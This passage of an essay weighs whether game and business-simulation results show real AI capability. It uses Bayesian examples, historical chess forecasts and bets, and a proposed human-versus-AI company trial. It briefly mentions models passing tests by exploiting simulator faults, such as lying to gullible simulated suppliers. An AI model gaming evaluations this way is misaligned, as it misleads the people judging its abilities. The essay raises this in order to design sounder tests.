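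Models now complete simulated years of business involving thousands of messages, so they can do long tasks, although a vending business can recover from most mistakes. The defeats in *CivBench* do not support Barak and Edelman's argument either, because the threats were visible well before the end. Testing their argument requires a comparison with teams of people who have AI advisers, which neither test included.

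### The complaint about moving standards

Supporters of AI complain that sceptics set a test, watch a machine pass it and then decide that it never mattered. Kasparov said in 1989 that a computer able to beat the world champion would also be able to write the best plays, which he considered impossible. Eight years later he lost to a computer that could not write a play at all. He was wrong both about whether a computer could win and about what winning required. It is therefore reasonable to stop using chess as a test of general intelligence.

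Dreyfus's case reflects less well on the sceptics. He wrote in the 1960s that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and he repeated a story about one losing to a ten-year-old. Papert then arranged for him to play a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost. He replied that he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction. According to CASTAC, a blog on the anthropology of technology, Greenblatt later remarked that Dreyfus was not a particularly good player. The loss still counts against Dreyfus's claim, because that claim was about amateur chess.

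Papert thought the result left Dreyfus with two poor options. If he dismissed Greenblatt's program because it was not a world champion, his warnings applied only to superhuman ability, which was not the field's only goal. If he admitted the program was a significant advance, his method for finding the limits of computers had just given a wrong answer.

After a machine passes a test, a sceptic can fairly reject the test by showing that the machine won without the ability the test was meant to measure, as when a Counter-Strike bot wins through fast reflexes. The rejection is more convincing if the sceptic described that possibility beforehand, as the ARC Prize Foundation did when it said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove general intelligence. A sceptic who gave a machine a 5% chance of passing should conclude, if it passes, that either the machine is more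 capable or the test is easier than they thought.

Enthusiasts change their standards too. Mitchell mentions attempts to redefine "full self-driving" so that existing cars would qualify. Treating every win as a milestone and every loss as a temporary fault is no better than dismissing every win and treating every loss as a lasting limit.

### How far a pass should change someone's mind

Most of these objections are reasons to think a system could pass a test without the ability the test is meant to measure. Probability theory shows how much this possibility weakens the evidence.

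Suppose a sceptic gives a 10% chance to the claim that a certain model has sound commercial judgement. The sceptic thinks the model would be 90% likely to pass a business game if the claim were true and 60% likely to pass if it were false, perhaps by exploiting the simulator. Imagine 1,000 such models. Of the 100 with sound judgement, 90 pass. Of the 900 without it, 540 pass. Only 90 of the 630 models that pass have the ability, so the sceptic should move from 10% to

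90/(90 + 540) ≈ 14%

A better test, which only 10% of the models without the ability would pass, would produce 90 false successes alongside the 90 genuine ones. The sceptic should then be 50% confident that a model that passes has the ability. The table gives the same calculation for people who start with other views.

| Belief before the test | After a pass that 60% would achieve without the ability | After a pass that 10% would achieve without the ability |
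|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 50% |
| 50% | 60% | 90% |
| 80% | 86% | 97% |

A sceptic who is 14% confident that a model has a capability and an enthusiast who is 86% confident may both have reasoned correctly from the same result. Repeated passes on a weak test would bring their estimates closer only slowly, so it is usually better to improve the test, for instance by using held-out games or fixing the faults that let a model exploit the simulator.

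Adding stages to a weak test may not strengthen the evidence if the stages share a fault. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have sound judgement, and each of three business games is passed by 90% of those models and 10% of the rest. If the results were independent, 72.9 of the 100 models with sound judgement would pass all three games (100 × 0.9³), compared with 0.9 of the 900 without it (900 × 0.1³). A sceptic's belief that a model has sound judgement would rise from 10% to 98.8% after it passed all three. But suppose the games share one fault, such as simulated suppliers who believe any lie. The 90 models that exploit it in the first game will exploit it in the other two. If the 90 capable models that passed the first game also pass the others, the sceptic's belief should stay at 50%, the same as after the first game.

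Real series lie between these extremes. Multiplying is correct only if, among models without the ability, passing one stage does not make passing the next more likely. That is rarely true of language models, because a generally stronger model tends to do better at everything, as the high correlations in *Game2Real-Bench* suggest. A second business game by the same designers adds little evidence, while a real shop adds more because its customers and suppliers do not share the simulator's faults.

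Failures also need careful interpretation. In the better test, 10 of the 100 capable models fail, along with 810 of the 900 others, so a failure lowers the sceptic's belief that a model is capable from 10% to about 1%. That is strong evidence about this model in this harness, but very weak evidence that no AI will ever pass. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that some AI will pass within five years. Today's model would probably fail either way, say with a probability of 90% if a later one will pass and 100% if none will. Its failure should lower the 50% only to 47%. On ARC-AGI-3, AI systems went from near-total failure to a perfect score within eight months.

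### Bets and forecasts

Forecasts with dates show who changed their mind and who was right. Mitchell collects several from well-known researchers, and there are others in the history of games.

| Forecast or bet | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1958: a computer will be world chess champion within ten years | Wrong; Deep Blue won in 1997 |
| Simon, 1960: within twenty years, machines will do any work a person can | Wrong |
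| Shannon, 1961: a machine close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years | Wrong |
| David Levy, 1968: no computer will beat him at chess within ten years | Levy won the bet |
| Allis, 1994: Go will stay too hard for computers for at least another decade | Right; AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 |
| Shane Legg, 2008: AI will pass human level in the mid-2020s | Disputed, partly because people define human level differently |

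Simon and Newell's chess forecast came true about thirty years late, but anyone who had said it would never come true was more wrong. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* reports that even in 1984, a panel of specialists at a computing conference could not agree on whether a machine would ever defeat the best human player.

Levy's bet is the clearest early example of a sceptic and his opponents agreeing on a test. Levy, an International Master, bet John McCarthy and others that no program would beat him in a chess match within ten years. In 1978 he beat the leading program, Chess 4.7, by 3½ to 1½ and collected his winnings. The result was a poor guide to later progress, however, and Deep Thought beat him 4–0 in 1989.

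More recently, in December 2024, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies' claims, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage bet on whether AI would complete at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. One task is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it. If AI reaches eight, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. On the money alone, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning (20,000/22,000) to break even, so he showed how confident he was by accepting these odds.

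The deadline is still a year away. The ARC-AGI-3 results would not settle the video-game task, because that task, like Togelius's challenge, also covers long games played in real time. The bet depends on eight tasks out of ten, so its outcome alone will provide little evidence about how well AI plays games.

### A demonstration both sides could accept

The closest precedent for the comparison Barak and Edelman call for is advanced chess, in which teams of one person and one program play each other. Kasparov introduced it after losing to Deep Blue, as Verdict describes. Barak and Edelman report that in the 1990s and 2000s such teams consistently beat programs playing alone. They know of no major tournament of this kind since AlphaZero, presumably because the person no longer contributes anything. They would expect the advantage of such teams to last longer in business, where no one can plan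 by working out every reply.

A simulated company could test the claim that an AI in charge will earn more over three simulated years than people who make the decisions with the same AI as their adviser. To keep either side from reinterpreting the result afterwards, sceptics and proponents would write down before the first run how large a difference counts as a win, how many runs there will be, the rules for excluding a faulty run, and how likely each side thinks a win is if the claim is true and if it is false.

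Four kinds of player would run the same company.

| Player | How it makes decisions |
|---|---|
| AI in charge | The model decides everything and need not explain its strategy |
| People with an AI adviser | The model forecasts results and explains its suggestions, and people decide |
| People alone | People decide without AI |
| Simple program | Fixed rules for prices and stock |

The adviser has to explain how each suggestion would improve something people can measure, such as revenue or market share. That restriction comes from Barak and Edelman, who contrast it with an AI chief executive whose strategy people would have to follow on trust. The simple program is a check on the game. If the program earned as much as the others, the game would not be measuring strategic judgement.

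An independent group would write several versions of the game and keep them secret from AI developers and players. In some versions, the customers' behaviour would change halfway through, to address Gigerenzer's objection. Sceptics would choose the rival companies and could spend weeks looking for strategies that defeat the AI, as researchers did with KataGo. The organisers would publish recordings of every run, including failures, so anyone could check whether a profit came from good management or from lying to a gullible supplier.

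The games should vary in length and unpredictability, because the two sides expect different patterns. If Barak and Edelman are right, an AI in charge may do better in short, predictable games, but its lead over people with advisers should shrink as the games become longer and less predictable. A lead that grew would be strong evidence against their view. Random events also make any lead harder to detect, so a disappointing result in an unpredictable game might only mean that the organisers ran too few companies. They would need about 63 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. GPT-6 Astra costs $810 for a simulated year of Vending-Bench 2, so at that rate one year for 63 AI-run companies would cost about $51,000, before paying any human players.

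If a person advised by the AI earned about as much as the AI in charge of its own company, the person might have accepted every suggestion, so that the AI was in effect running both companies. The recordings should therefore show how often people overruled their adviser and whether profits rose when they did. In a game with thousands of messages, people could not approve each one, so they might set prices and budgets once a simulated week and leave the rest to the model.

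Even a clear win for the AI would be evidence only about simulated companies. The two sides could agree in advance to repeat the comparison with real shops, where the designers' formulas don't determine what customers want. If only 10% of systems without the ability would pass each test, and the two tests had no faults in common, a sceptic who initially gave the AI a 10% chance of having the ability would raise that to about 50% after the first win and about 90% after the second.
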